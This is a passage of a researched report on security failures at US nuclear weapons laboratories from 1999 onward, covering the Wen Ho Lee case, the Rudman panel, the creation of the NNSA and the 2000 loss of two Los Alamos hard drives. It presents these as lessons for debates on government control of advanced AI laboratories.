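# Security lapses at US nuclear weapons laboratories since 1999 and why reforms did not end them

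## How the US nuclear weapons laboratories are run and guarded

The United States designs its nuclear weapons at three national laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. The federal government owns the laboratories and the plants that make weapon parts, and hires universities and companies to run them. Since 1999 these sites have had repeated serious security failures. A scientist at Los Alamos copied classified files onto unmarked disks, two hard drives with weapon design data went missing there, a contract employee took classified documents home, and in 2012 intruders got into Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium. The government responded with new rules, new managers and a new agency, but the lapses continued.

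People who debate government control of advanced AI look at the weapons laboratories because a state-run AI laboratory would have much the same task. It would have to let thousands of researchers work with secrets that anyone with access can copy, while keeping those secrets from spies and thieves. No existing institution is a closer match, and there are more than two decades of public audits and investigations of the weapons laboratories.

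### Three laboratories and a uranium plant

*The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (Woolf and Werner 2021), a survey written for Congress, describes how the laboratories divide the work. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia designs the non-nuclear components that arm, fuze and fire a weapon. Los Alamos can also make small numbers of pits, the plutonium cores of modern weapons. It was founded in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The government set up Livermore in 1952 as a companion to Los Alamos and, at times, a competitor. In 2021 Los Alamos had about 12,700 employees, Livermore 7,400 and Sandia 14,500.

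Y-12, at Oak Ridge, is a factory rather than a laboratory, but this report covers its security failures because the plant comes under the same federal agency as the laboratories and works under the same kind of contract. Y-12 enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Its workers now make uranium components for warheads, take old warheads apart and look after the country's main store of highly enriched uranium.

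Much of the laboratories' work is unrelated to nuclear weapons. In *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the laboratory did over 1,200 projects for other agencies and outside customers in a single year. It also did its own research on subjects including climate modelling and medical technology. More than a quarter of its career employees worked in more than one of its main programme areas. Secret and open research take place on the same campus and often involve the same people.

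### Who owns the sites and who runs them

The Department of Energy (DOE) oversees the laboratories. It is an odd home for a weapons programme, because Congress created it in 1977 in response to the oil crisis, but Congress also gave it the nuclear weapons work of older agencies. By fiscal 1999 weapons work, including the clean-up of old weapons sites, took $11.6 billion of the department's $16.6 billion budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy* (1999). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE that Congress created after the espionage scandal of 1999, runs the weapons programme. The NNSA keeps a local federal staff at each site, called the site office (later the field office).

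The level below the site office is the management and operating contractor, the university or company that runs the laboratory. For decades the University of California, a nonprofit operator, ran both Los Alamos and Livermore. Companies formed for the purpose took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007. Triad National Security, the present operator of Los Alamos, won its contract in 2018. A subsidiary of Honeywell has run Sandia since 2017.

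A physicist at Los Alamos therefore works for the contractor, not the government. Each year the NNSA tells the contractor what work it wants and how it will judge the results, and DOE writes the security rules. The contractor hires the staff, turns the rules into local procedures and is responsible for making sure people follow them. In a later review of the NNSA's recruiting, GAO counted about 1,800 federal staff overseeing more than 55,000 contractor employees, or roughly one for every thirty. Many of those federal staff have jobs other than security.

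The guards are contractor employees as well. GAO's *Nuclear Security*, testimony to Congress from March 2010, reported over 2,300 of them across the six sites with a long-term mission to store and process the most dangerous nuclear material. Each site had its own guard contract and union agreement, so pay, staffing and training differed among sites.

### Protecting classified information

The sites guard both information and nuclear material. Much of the information is Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's category for secret facts about weapon design, the production of nuclear material and related matters. It is stored on paper, on computer networks and on classified removable electronic media, meaning disks, drives and similar portable devices. Metal weapon parts are also classified, because their shape can reveal a design. Los Alamos staff disposed of old ones by melting them, grinding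 them into shapes that revealed nothing, or blowing them up.

To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know. A clearance is the government's judgment, after a background investigation, that it can trust the person with secrets. Need to know means that the person's job requires the particular information, so even a cleared weapons designer is not entitled to read every secret at the laboratory.

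When nobody is using classified matter it belongs in an approved container, a vault or a vault-type room, which is a locked and alarmed room where people may also work with the material. The more sensitive documents and media are "accountable", which means that the laboratory must log each item and be able to say where it is. In early 2008, by GAO's figures, Los Alamos had:

- over 4,300 accountable pieces of removable media, down from a peak of 87,000 in 2003
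- just over 6,000 accountable documents
- around 9 million other classified documents, of a low enough level that no system tracked them individually
- about 60,000 classified parts
- 111 vault-type rooms.

A complete inventory of the accountable items is useful, but it covers only a small fraction of what a spy might want. Los Alamos could account individually for roughly one document or disk in every nine hundred. If an employee walked out with one of the other 9 million documents, no inventory would show it missing, and the laboratory would have to rely on a search at the door or on the employee's honesty.

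In practice, the technical divisions, where the scientists worked, had been running their own vault-type rooms, classified networks and accountability systems, while security specialists advised them and checked their work. By 2008 the laboratory was transferring some of this work to the specialists. It had put all its accountable documents into one library and built a "super vault-type room" where security staff looked after 65 percent of the accountable media and did the copying and mailing for everyone else.

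### Protecting nuclear material

The laboratories guard plutonium and highly enriched uranium against theft and against attackers who would reach the material and hold it. DOE sorts this material into four categories. Category I is weapons-grade material in certain forms and quantities, and the other three are of lower strategic significance. DOE also divides its sites into nested security areas, with stricter security further in, and the category of material determines how far in it must be kept. The counts below are GAO's for Los Alamos in December 2007.

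| Security area | What it may hold | Main safeguards | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property Protection Area | Nothing classified | Locks, access controls, warning signs, guards | 243 |
| Limited Area | Classified matter in approved storage; Category III material | Barriers, means to detect unauthorised entry, escorts for visitors | 320 |
| Exclusion Area | The same as a Limited Area | More barriers; escorts for visitors who lack a clearance and a need to know | 33 |
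| Protected Area | Classified matter; Category II material | Perimeter sensors, vehicle barriers, searches on the way in and out, identity checks | 9 |
| Material Access Area | Classified matter; Category I material | Barriers that hold an intruder up long enough to matter | 1 |

Another 27 facilities had a mixture of levels or no set level. The only Material Access Area was Plutonium Facility 4, the one building at Los Alamos with Category I material.

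The layers work in sequence. A sensor on the fence detects an intruder, a camera lets an operator see whether a person or a deer set off the alarm, and walls and doors slow the intruder down so that armed guards can arrive before the intruder reaches the material. The delay helps only if someone knows about the intrusion, and people learn to ignore a sensor that constantly gives false alarms. If a piece of equipment breaks, the site is supposed to use a compensatory measure, such as an extra patrol, until the repair is done.

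After the September 2001 attacks, DOE set out to give guards at sites with weapons-grade material training and capabilities like the military's, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010). DOE tests the guards with force-on-force exercises, in which a tactical team plays terrorists trying to seize nuclear material. George Lobsenz, a trade reporter, wrote that one exercise at Livermore ended with the mock terrorists in control of a simulated load, according to some of his sources.

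Fences and guards do little to stop a cleared employee from carrying out a disk in a pocket, because that person has a badge and a reason to be in the building. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, whereas missing plutonium should show up the next time someone weighs the stock. Even that check can fail, and federal inspectors had recently faulted Los Alamos for unreliable accounting when material moved around inside a facility. A site can guard its perimeter well and its information badly, or the reverse, so a failure at Y-12's fence is weak evidence about how Los Alamos looks after its disks.

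### The size of the task at Los Alamos

Los Alamos covers about 40 square miles and has some 2,700 structures. In fiscal 2007 it had about 13,000 employees and a budget of about $2.7 billion. Security accounted for $188 million of that, or 7 percent. Of the security budget, $140 million went to operations, which had a staff of over 900, and $48 million went to two construction projects. A lack of money alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lapses, although the total doesn't show whether the laboratory spent it in the right places.

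The layout of Los Alamos makes classified material harder to protect. The Manhattan Project's planners scattered the buildings for safety and security. Sixty years later, NNSA security officials told GAO that because of the distances, programmes sharing classified items had to keep moving them and handing them over, and that every handover was a chance to lose track of something. Ninety-four facilities had access to the classified network and sixty had vault-type rooms. In *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Gregory Friedman, then DOE's Inspector General, counted over 2,700 separate classified operations on the site, so a rule that 99 percent of them followed would still leave about 27 exceptions.

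### Who checks, and what they can do about it

Several bodies check the contractor's security. The site office surveys it every year, largely for compliance with DOE and NNSA directives. DOE's Office of Independent Oversight also inspects it, typically every 18 months. The two reviews cover much the same ground, from guards and locks to personnel and computer security, and both grade each topic green, yellow or red. The laboratory must correct the problems that the independent inspectors find. In April 2008, their inspection of Livermore found significant weaknesses, above all in the guards' ability to protect weapons-grade material, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2009).

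The Inspector General, DOE's internal but independent investigator, decides what to audit. GAO does the same for Congress. GAO can recommend changes and embarrass people publicly, but it cannot order a laboratory to do anything. Since 1990, GAO has kept DOE's contractor management on its High Risk List of the federal activities that concern it most. The contractors also assess themselves through what DOE calls contractor assurance systems, and federal overseers rely on the results.

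The laboratories have been inspected often. Between fiscal 2000 and 2008, the independent office did four full assessments of Los Alamos and the site office did seven surveys.

The mildest and most routine penalty is a cut in the award fee, the part of the contractor's pay that depends on its yearly rating. For fiscal 2008, the Los Alamos operator could earn at most $1.43 million for physical security and $1.2 million for cyber security. These sums were small compared with a $2.7 billion budget, though a serious enough incident could also lower the operator's fee in other rating categories.

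DOE can also fine a contractor for breaking the rules on classified information, and the Secretary of Energy can issue a compliance order, which lists specific corrections and sets a deadline. Los Alamos received such an order in July 2007, and each violation of it could have cost the operator up to $100,000 per day.

The heaviest penalty is losing the contract. The University of California had held the Los Alamos contract for half a century when DOE put it out to competition in 2005, partly because of repeated security problems. A new company, Los Alamos National Security, won the contract with the university as one of its four partners.

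## 1999: the espionage scandal, the Rudman report and a new agency

The scandal of 1999 grew out of a classified Chinese report that an American intelligence agency obtained in 1995. The report described technical features of seven US thermonuclear warheads, including the W-88, the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile. Officials called it the "walk-in" document, and it led many of them to believe that China had a spy in the American weapons programme.

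The public learned of the affair mostly through a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, which released its findings in May 1999. According to Arms Control Today's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, the committee concluded that DOE's security was so inadequate that China had acquired classified information on seven types of warhead. Some politicians went further, including Senator Frank Murkowski, who told a hearing that the Chinese had stolen design information on virtually all of the most advanced US weapons, according to the U.S. Senate's *The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on DOE* (2000).

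The evidence was weaker than that. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a group of outside advisers who reviewed the same intelligence for President Clinton, could not establish when or why the Chinese report was written, or why anyone had given it to the United States. Key facts about the W-88 had been available to many government and military bodies since at least 1983, so the leak could have come from somewhere other than a laboratory.

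The board preferred the intelligence agencies' damage assessment of April 1999. The agencies concluded that China had obtained at least basic design information on several modern warheads, and that espionage had probably sped up its weapons programme. They did not know whether China had any blueprints. They thought it was more likely to use the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and they saw no new Chinese weapon in service as a result. On this account, nobody knew who had done the spying or where.

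### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

DOE's intelligence office, and later the FBI, investigated the loss of only one of the seven warhead designs. They looked only at bomb designers in the national laboratories, and only at a four-year period. The investigation focused almost from the outset on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist and naturalised US citizen, according to *Wen Ho Lee's Settlement*, a defence of Lee in an American Physical Society newsletter.

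Investigators never showed that Lee had leaked information about the W-88, but they discovered that he had copied a large amount of other weapons data. In April 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson confirmed that classified weapons codes, the programs used to simulate a nuclear explosion, had been transferred from Los Alamos's classified computers to an unclassified system. Lee had moved the files there and then copied them onto portable tapes.

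He described one such copy under oath, in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000). In 1994 he used an unsecured computer to copy a file of national defence information onto a tape that the lawyers called Tape L. He knew he was not allowed to have the tape outside the secure area of X Division, where the weapons designers worked, but he kept it anyway. The government wanted to know what had happened to seven tapes in all.

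DOE had known for years that this kind of copying was possible. In 1986 its inspectors warned that an authorised user at one weapons laboratory might be able to remove a file's classification and move it to the open part of the computer system undetected. The FBI also missed a chance to search its suspect's work computers. He had signed waivers in 1995 that let the laboratory monitor them, but the bureau did not learn of the waivers until about 1999. Meanwhile, one of its lawyers had advised that a search would need approval under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law on wiretaps and searches in spying cases. If agents had known of the waivers, they might have found the files years earlier.

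Los Alamos fired Lee in March 1999, and in December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts. Thirty-nine were under the Atomic Energy Act, and each carried a possible life sentence. According to a House member's speech in the Congressional Record (2000), the rest were ten counts of unlawfully obtaining defence information and ten of wilfully keeping it. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving secrets to China or anyone else. Nobody seriously disputed that he had made the tapes, so the central question was his motive.

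Judge James Parker refused bail after a three-day hearing because prosecutors convinced him that Lee's release would endanger the country. Lee spent the following months in solitary confinement, apart from one hour a week with his family. By August 2000 Parker had seen more of the evidence and ordered Lee's release, but the government appealed. According to The Nation's *No Defense*, the government said only a week before the case ended that releasing Lee could put "hundreds of millions of lives" at risk.

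In a settlement on 13 September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to the count about Tape L and the government dropped the other 58. His sentence was the 278 days he had already served, though federal guidelines suggested 37 to 41 months. In return, he agreed to explain under oath what he had done with the tapes and to answer the government's questions six hours a day for ten days.

Parker told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and that 278 days in custody was "not unjust" for it. He also apologised for the conditions in which the government had held Lee, and said that its top decision makers had "embarrassed our entire nation". He was perplexed that officials who had called Lee a grave danger would now free him with almost no restrictions.

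Lee's defenders suspected that prosecutors had singled him out because of his Chinese ancestry. His lawyers had asked for documents that might show this, including a DOE task force report on racial profiling, and Parker had ordered the government to produce them. The case was settled shortly before the government was due to give the judge a large volume of material, so the court never ruled on the claim. The defenders also pointed out that on the day of the indictment Lee's lawyers had offered a polygraph test about the missing tapes, but a prosecutor replied in court that the lawyers had later withdrawn the offer.

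The government argued that it needed Lee's cooperation more than a long sentence. In *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*, Freeh presented the plea as a way to find out what had happened to the codes. In remarks collected by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Clinton thought someone should examine whether the government had met the high standard for holding a person without bail, but he called the offence "very serious".

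No court found that Lee had passed anything to anyone, and he swore that he had never let an unauthorised person see the files. Nor did anyone prove that the W-88 information had come from Los Alamos. But the facts that Lee admitted were still damaging to the laboratory. A cleared employee had put Restricted Data on a tape and taken it out of the secure area, and the laboratory's computer controls had not stopped him.

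### The Rudman report

Clinton had asked his advisory board in March 1999 to examine security at the weapons laboratories. Its chairman, the former Republican senator Warren Rudman, led a four-member panel with Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency; Sidney Drell, a physicist; and Stephen Friedman, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs. In 90 days the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses, reviewed more than 700 documents and visited five laboratories and plants. Their report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, came out in June.

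The panel's main criticism was of how the sites handled people and information. It found their physical security good on the whole and in places excessive. Los Alamos, for example, had more than four weapons for each armed officer. The panel wrote that foreign agents probably couldn't shoot their way into a laboratory, but they could apply for a pass, walk in and start a conversation. DOE had given some people clearances merely to shorten their walk from the car to the office, and background checks could take years.

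Rudman and his colleagues traced these faults to two causes, one of which was unclear authority. When the panel asked senior DOE officials whom they reported to, the usual answer was "It depends." Sandia had at one point answered to nine DOE security organisations. Headquarters offices, regional field offices and local site staff all gave the laboratories instructions, which sometimes conflicted. When something went wrong, it was hard to identify who had been responsible for preventing it.

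Frequent changes of leadership made this worse. There had been nine energy secretaries in 22 years, and officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave. In 1990 a task force set up by Secretary James Watkins criticised DOE's management of security and proposed changes, most of which lapsed when a new administration arrived two years later. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list in 1996, but his successors dropped it.

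The other cause was a culture that the panel described as hostile to security, and it gave persuasive examples. In an area of one laboratory that foreign visitors often used, someone found an unlocked safe containing restricted data, which guards had not checked for months. A manager reportedly suggested that this was not a lapse, because a person had to jiggle the lock to open the door. Another laboratory was told to check outgoing email for secrets, but it read the messages and not the attachments. *Big Changes in Store for DOE Weapons Labs* (1999), a report from the American Institute of Physics, records that Rudman told senators of a broken lock on a door guarding sensitive nuclear information that took 35 months to fix.

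The panel's diagnosis warrants caution. Many witnesses spoke on condition of anonymity, so outsiders could not check what they said. Nearly everyone the panel asked agreed that the laboratories had a distinctive culture, but they disagreed about what it was. An unlocked safe might result from arrogance, or from nobody being clearly responsible for checking it. The difference matters because Congress can change who reports to whom, but it cannot change attitudes by law.

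The panel cited other government agencies as evidence that secrecy and good science could go together. Its best example was the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and runs US spy satellites and, like DOE, depends on contractors. Security officers there took part in decisions from the start of a project, and line managers answered for breaches. The office managed over 1,000 contracts with about 250 contracting officers, while DOE had some 6,000 people in its field offices alone. The panel also praised NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, but those comparisons are weaker because neither looks after the country's warhead designs.

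#### Two options and a warning

The panel concluded that DOE could not reform itself and offered Congress two ways to remove the weapons programme from the department's ordinary management. The first was a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, whose director would report only to the secretary. The second was an independent agency like NASA, whose head would report to the president. Under either plan, the new agency would have its own lawyers, personnel office, inspector general, budget and security chief, and its director would serve at least five years. Contractors would still run the laboratories, and the panel ruled out transferring them to the Defense Department.

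The report stated no firm preference between the two. But at the Senate hearing, Rudman argued for the semi-autonomous agency, because full independence might cut the laboratories' non-weapons research off from the rest of DOE.

The panel also wanted the new agency to cut all ties with DOE's field offices, a large change to recommend when, as it admitted, its "short review time" had not let it explore the question fully. Contractors need day-to-day oversight, and a small liaison office would see less than a large one, even if it gave clearer instructions.

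Rudman and his colleagues called reorganisation perhaps necessary but "almost certainly" not sufficient, because security depended on how people at the laboratories behaved each day. They praised Richardson's energy but doubted that his reforms would last. They thought his successor, not having lived through the scandal, would probably care less, and that the bureaucracy was capable of undoing the reforms. They also said Richardson had overstated the case when he assured Americans that their nuclear secrets were now "safe and secure".

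### What the reforms were meant to fix

The reforms began before the scandal, in February 1998, when Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61 to repair DOE's counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies. The laboratories had left this work to part-time officers with little experience. In fiscal 1997 the department spent only $2.3 million of the $3.7 million it had budgeted for counterintelligence. The number of foreign visitors to key weapons laboratories had risen from 3,800 a year in the late 1980s to 5,900 by the mid-1990s, and checks on them had become looser.

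The directive created a separate counterintelligence office under a senior FBI official with direct access to the energy secretary. It made laboratory directors accountable for counterintelligence at their sites and required DOE to write counterintelligence goals into the operating contracts. Officials had wanted a presidential order because they expected the department to ignore one from its own secretary. Even so, the implementation plan reached the laboratories only in March 1999, more than a year after Clinton signed the directive. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board blamed resistance inside DOE for much of the delay, though it also noted that the energy secretary had changed during that period.

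No single office at headquarters was in charge of security, so several offices issued overlapping instructions and competed for money. To fix this, Richardson announced a "security czar" in May 1999. The czar, the retired Air Force general Eugene Habiger, headed a new office that combined security policy, computer security and emergency operations. Richardson also created a separate inspection office that reported directly to him, so that the people who wrote the rules would not be the only ones judging whether sites followed them.

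The panel thought the czar would have less power than his title suggested. He needed a council's approval to issue policy, but he had no seat on it, and most of its members were programme managers whom his policies would restrain. Unless he also controlled the security budget, he could do little more than give advice.

Polygraph tests were aimed at insiders who already had clearances. Background checks were slow, and in practice DOE renewed clearances on a lower standard than it granted them. Someone under FBI investigation for spying could even get a clearance renewed. DOE staff fought the polygraph tests, and the department accepted them only after the National Security Advisor and the Director of Central Intelligence intervened. By June 1999 DOE still had no effective polygraph programme.

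The Lee case soon gave the sceptics some support. The plea agreement allowed the government to test him again, but both sides acknowledged that the results might be open to conflicting interpretations. Parker said he certainly agreed, given what had already happened in the case. A test that can't settle a case examined this closely is a doubtful way to screen thousands of employees, although fear of it might still deter some misconduct.

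The computer reforms dealt most directly with what Lee had done. In April 1999 DOE temporarily shut down the classified computers at all three laboratories for a security review. Its measures included a Nine-Point Plan to correct weak controls over classified systems, followed by the Six Further Enhancements to close remaining gaps. DOE ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified data to an unclassified system. A rule against copying had not stopped Lee, and security depends much less on users obeying that rule when a machine has no working drive or port through which data can leave.

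Richardson also announced continual monitoring of computers for improper use, controls on removable drives and media, better training, and on-screen warnings that the government could search any machine. He planned to ask Congress for an extra $50 million over two years for computer security. Yet the Rudman panel reported in June that an employee could still download weapons secrets onto a tape and carry it out in a pocket. DOE had an $18 billion budget, so the panel did not believe money was the obstacle. As late as 2006, investigators found open ports on classified computers at Los Alamos.

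The panel tended to treat laboratory staff's resistance as a symptom of the security problem, but their objections deserve consideration. Officials at one laboratory at first refused to fix a weakness because critics had shown only that a loss was possible, not how likely it was. Asking about likelihood is reasonable when every precaution takes time from research, but it is a poor reason to leave a weakness open to spies, because a successful spy leaves little evidence from which to estimate the odds.

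The other worry was that tighter security would damage the science. DOE officials argued that an open environment helped the laboratories innovate and attract good researchers. The panel accepted much of this. It noted that the original bomb project had relied heavily on immigrant scientists, called the foreign visitor programme valuable and wanted it to continue with better checks. It disagreed with the objectors mainly because it refused to accept that research made the loss of secrets unavoidable.

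### An agency inside the department

Congress took up the Rudman plan at once. One bill from Representative Mac Thornberry and another from Senators Pete Domenici, Jon Kyl and Murkowski would put the laboratories and weapons plants under a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE. On 22 June 1999 four Senate committees held a joint hearing on the report, which Senate historians believed was unprecedented. Senator Jim Bunning complained that Congress had already received 19 reports on security lapses in the weapons complex and that nobody had taken responsibility for any of them.

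Richardson opposed the bills and had earlier said he would recommend a veto. According to Arms Control Today's *'Rudman Report' Adds Fuel to DOE Reorganization Fire*, he objected mainly because the new agency could set its own security, counterintelligence and safety policies. He had just created strong central offices to set these policies for the whole department, and the bills would exempt the sites that most needed that oversight. He also feared that the bills would harm the laboratories' other research, and asked senators not to "build a Berlin Wall" between science and defence. He would have accepted a new under secretary, but not a separate agency.

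Richardson and Congress both wanted clear responsibility, but Richardson expected to get it by strengthening the secretary, and Congress by keeping the rest of the department out of the weapons programme. Richardson's approach depended on secretaries continuing to care about security, which the panel had just predicted they would not. Congress's approach would protect the programme from a neglectful secretary but make it harder for an active one to intervene.

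Congress created the NNSA in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2000, which Clinton signed in October 1999. But he authorised Energy Secretary Richardson to "perform all duties and functions" of the new agency's head, arguing that the new structure might keep Richardson from managing the weapons complex effectively. Arms Control Today's *Latest Los Alamos Security Debacle Prompts Hearings on DOE* (2000) reports that this angered Republicans, who had meant the agency to be more independent.

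When the NNSA began work on 1 March 2000, many of its senior officials were DOE officials with a second title, an arrangement known as "dual-hatting". Orr, in *Hill blasts DOE security*, published a list of them:

| Official | Post at DOE | Post at the NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene Habiger | Security czar | Chief of defense nuclear security |
| Edward Curran | Director of counterintelligence | Chief of defense nuclear counterintelligence |
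| John Gilligan | Chief information officer | Interim chief information officer |
| Mary Anne Sullivan | General counsel | General counsel |
| Ernest Moniz | Under secretary | Interim director for nuclear weapons policy |

The list also included the managers of three field offices, a type of office the Rudman panel had wanted to separate completely from the new agency.

These double posts undercut the purpose of the law. Habiger worked for the secretary in one job and was supposed to work for the head of the NNSA in the other. If the secretary and the NNSA head disagreed about security, Habiger could hardly side against the secretary, who had given him both jobs. If the NNSA asked its lawyer whether it could refuse an instruction from the department, that lawyer would be working under the department's general counsel.

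A special panel of the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the arrangement broke the law. The panel read the act to mean that only the NNSA's head would report to the secretary, and that only the head would direct everyone else in the agency. It described the NNSA's management as nearly the same as the DOE structure that had allowed the earlier security failures. A former senior DOE official told Orr that the reform had mostly changed people's titles.

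Richardson answered that the arrangement was legal, that it covered fewer than 20 positions in an agency of about 3,000 federal staff, and that sharing a few officials kept the lines of authority clear. But the shared posts included those that controlled security, legal advice and computers, so their small number was beside the point. Representative John Spratt, a Democrat on the House panel, dissented from its findings and argued that the law itself had muddled authority by adding another layer of bureaucracy. That objection persisted after the dual posts ended, and in 2014 a panel appointed by Congress judged that the NNSA reform had failed.

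The agency also lacked a confirmed head for its first months. Clinton had nominated John Gordon, an Air Force general and deputy director of the CIA, but the Senate did not confirm him until 14 June 2000. By then senior DOE officials had known for two weeks that two hard drives containing weapons data were missing from a vault at Los Alamos.

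## 2000: the missing hard drives at Los Alamos

The missing drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), a group of weapons experts the government calls on when terrorists may have a nuclear device. The government set up the team in 1974 to help the FBI with such threats, and by 2000 it was a DOE programme. Its members came from the weapons laboratories and other nuclear sites and were on call 24 hours a day.

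Each drive was about the size of a deck of cards and fitted into a laptop in the team's tool kit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*, the two drives held diagrams and other details of American, French, Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons. The team needed this information to disable a bomb, but it could also help an enemy. At a hearing on 14 June 2000, Senator Jon Kyl pointed out that terrorists who knew the team's methods could booby-trap a stolen weapon against it (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Loss of National Security Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2001).

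The drives had to be portable because the team might have to fly out at very short notice. John Browne, the laboratory's director, testified in *Security Issues at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2000) that the team had taken them off site many times and always kept track of them.

### Who could get into the vault

The team kept its kit in a walk-in vault in X Division. To reach the vault, a person had to pass a badge check and a hand reader, and be on the division's access list, which had over a thousand names. The vault had its own list of 83 people. Twenty-six of them could go in alone, and the other 57 had to be escorted by one of the 26.

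During working hours, neither DOE nor the laboratory required the 26 to record their visits. They had to sign for what they took only if they were taking it out of the wider secure area. Browne compared them to librarians in charge of their own library. But congressional staff found that about half of the 26, including the vault's custodian, were not NEST members and had no need to know what was on the drives. Representative Fred Upton reported this in the House Committee on Commerce's *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000), and added that the laboratory had not changed the vault's combination since 1996, although the list of authorised people had changed. Someone who had left the programme might therefore still have known the combination.

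At the end of 1999, DOE's independent inspectors had nonetheless rated the laboratory's security "satisfactory", the highest of their three grades.

### From the wildfire to the photocopier

On the evening of Sunday 7 May 2000, a wildfire was approaching Los Alamos. Two NEST members asked the laboratory's emergency centre for permission to enter the vault and move the tool kit somewhere safer, in case the team had to respond to an emergency. The deputy director for operations agreed. When the two looked in the bag, they found that two hard drives were missing. They replaced them with two backup drives, locked the vault and moved the kit. They did not report the loss, although senior managers were at the emergency centre all night.

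The laboratory was closed from 8 to 22 May, and only firefighters, guards and other essential staff could enter. Eugene Habiger, DOE's security czar, visited on 19 May, but nobody told him about the drives. At least one NEST member went back into the vault on 22 May, and by 24 May the team had begun its own search for the drives, which lasted a week.

One innocent explanation for the missing drives was that the team had taken them to Livermore for an exercise with a simulated bomb in the first week of May. In late April there had been confusion about who would go and what equipment they would take. By 30 May, staff had ruled this explanation out. On 31 May they told X Division's managers, who alerted the laboratory's security division.

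Browne testified that he heard the news on the afternoon of 1 June, though T.J. Glauthier, the deputy energy secretary, gave the date as 31 May. The laboratory sent DOE headquarters a fax at 5:07 p.m. on 1 June, and Energy Secretary Bill Richardson and the FBI learned of the loss the next day.

Over the following weekend, pairs of searchers went through safes, vaults and offices. Security staff held more than 200 interviews with 85 people who had access to the vault. On 5 June Browne formally asked for outside help because, as he told senators, the laboratory had run out of ideas. Habiger arrived on 6 June with a joint DOE-FBI team. He also sent investigators to Livermore, and after ten interviews and several searches he was satisfied that the drives had never been there.

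The public learned of the loss on 12 June, the day DOE handed the investigation to the FBI. Two days later, senators questioned Browne and DOE officials next to an empty chair left for Richardson, who had declined to attend.

On Friday 16 June, investigators found both drives behind a photocopier in X Division. The copier was down the hall from the vault, in a room already searched more than once. One official told the Los Angeles Times that whoever had the drives had probably been afraid to come forward and had dropped them there. Senator Richard Shelby, chairman of the intelligence committee, found the discovery more alarming than the loss. He said that if someone had secretly put the drives back, the laboratory might have an insider hiding what they had done with them.

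### When the drives disappeared

Nobody could say how long the drives had been gone. The evidence pointed to several dates:

| Date in 2000 | Where the date comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | Laboratory audit after the year-2000 computer changeover | A formal, signed check found the drives in place |
| 28 March | FBI | Investigators' estimate of when the drives disappeared |
| 7 April | A NEST member | He told interviewers that he had seen the drives, but had made no written record |
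| 27 April | Another NEST member | He did not recall seeing the drives, but said he would have reacted if they had been missing |
| 7 May | Two NEST members | They found the drives missing |

The FBI's estimate of when the drives went missing contradicts the April sightings. On 14 June Habiger told senators that investigators were "absolutely sure" the drives had been in the vault on 7 April. A week later the FBI suspected that they had been missing since 28 March, according to Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000). Browne had little confidence in either sighting, and the man who reported the one on 27 April had inferred from his own careful habits that the drives were there.

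Howard Baker, a former Republican senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic representative, reviewed the case for Richardson and President Clinton. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), they concluded that the drives had been unaccounted for from 7 May to 16 June, or about six weeks, and "quite possibly" since January, which would make it five months. The 11-day absence reported by IT World Canada covers only the time between the laboratory's request for FBI help and the drives' discovery.

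How much harm was possible depends on when the drives disappeared. In the six weeks after 7 May, the laboratory was closed for two weeks and full of searchers for another two. If the drives disappeared in January, someone could have had them for four months before anybody noticed.

### The eight-hour rule

Under the rules, anyone who noticed the drives were missing had eight hours to tell the laboratory's associate director for nuclear weapons and its director of security. Counting from 7 May, the report was more than three weeks late. Edward Curran, DOE's head of counterintelligence, said investigators would have been in a much better position if they had heard sooner.

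Some employees told Baker and Hamilton that nobody had broken the rule. In their view, the drives were not truly missing until 30 May, when staff ruled out the exercise at Livermore. The security division confirmed the loss on 31 May, so the team had no duty to tell the laboratory's management before 1 June.

DOE's manual told anyone who knew of a "loss or potential compromise" of classified information to report it immediately, and the word "potential" covers cases in which people are still unsure. The two NEST members knew that the drives were not in the bag and did not know where they were. The argument for waiting isn't absurd, since scientists mislay things and a laboratory that treated every mislaid item as a loss would have many false alarms. But the laboratory's managers rejected the argument, and its security office denied ever having supported it. Baker and Hamilton thought that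 employees who could defend a three-week delay either did not understand the rules or did not respect them.

### Why nobody had to sign for the drives

Members of Congress said that tool-hire shops, Wal-Mart and a public library in Michigan kept better track of their property than Los Alamos did of what was in its vault. They asked why the laboratory had no record of who had taken the drives. This was partly because DOE had dropped most of its rules for tracking Secret documents eight years earlier.

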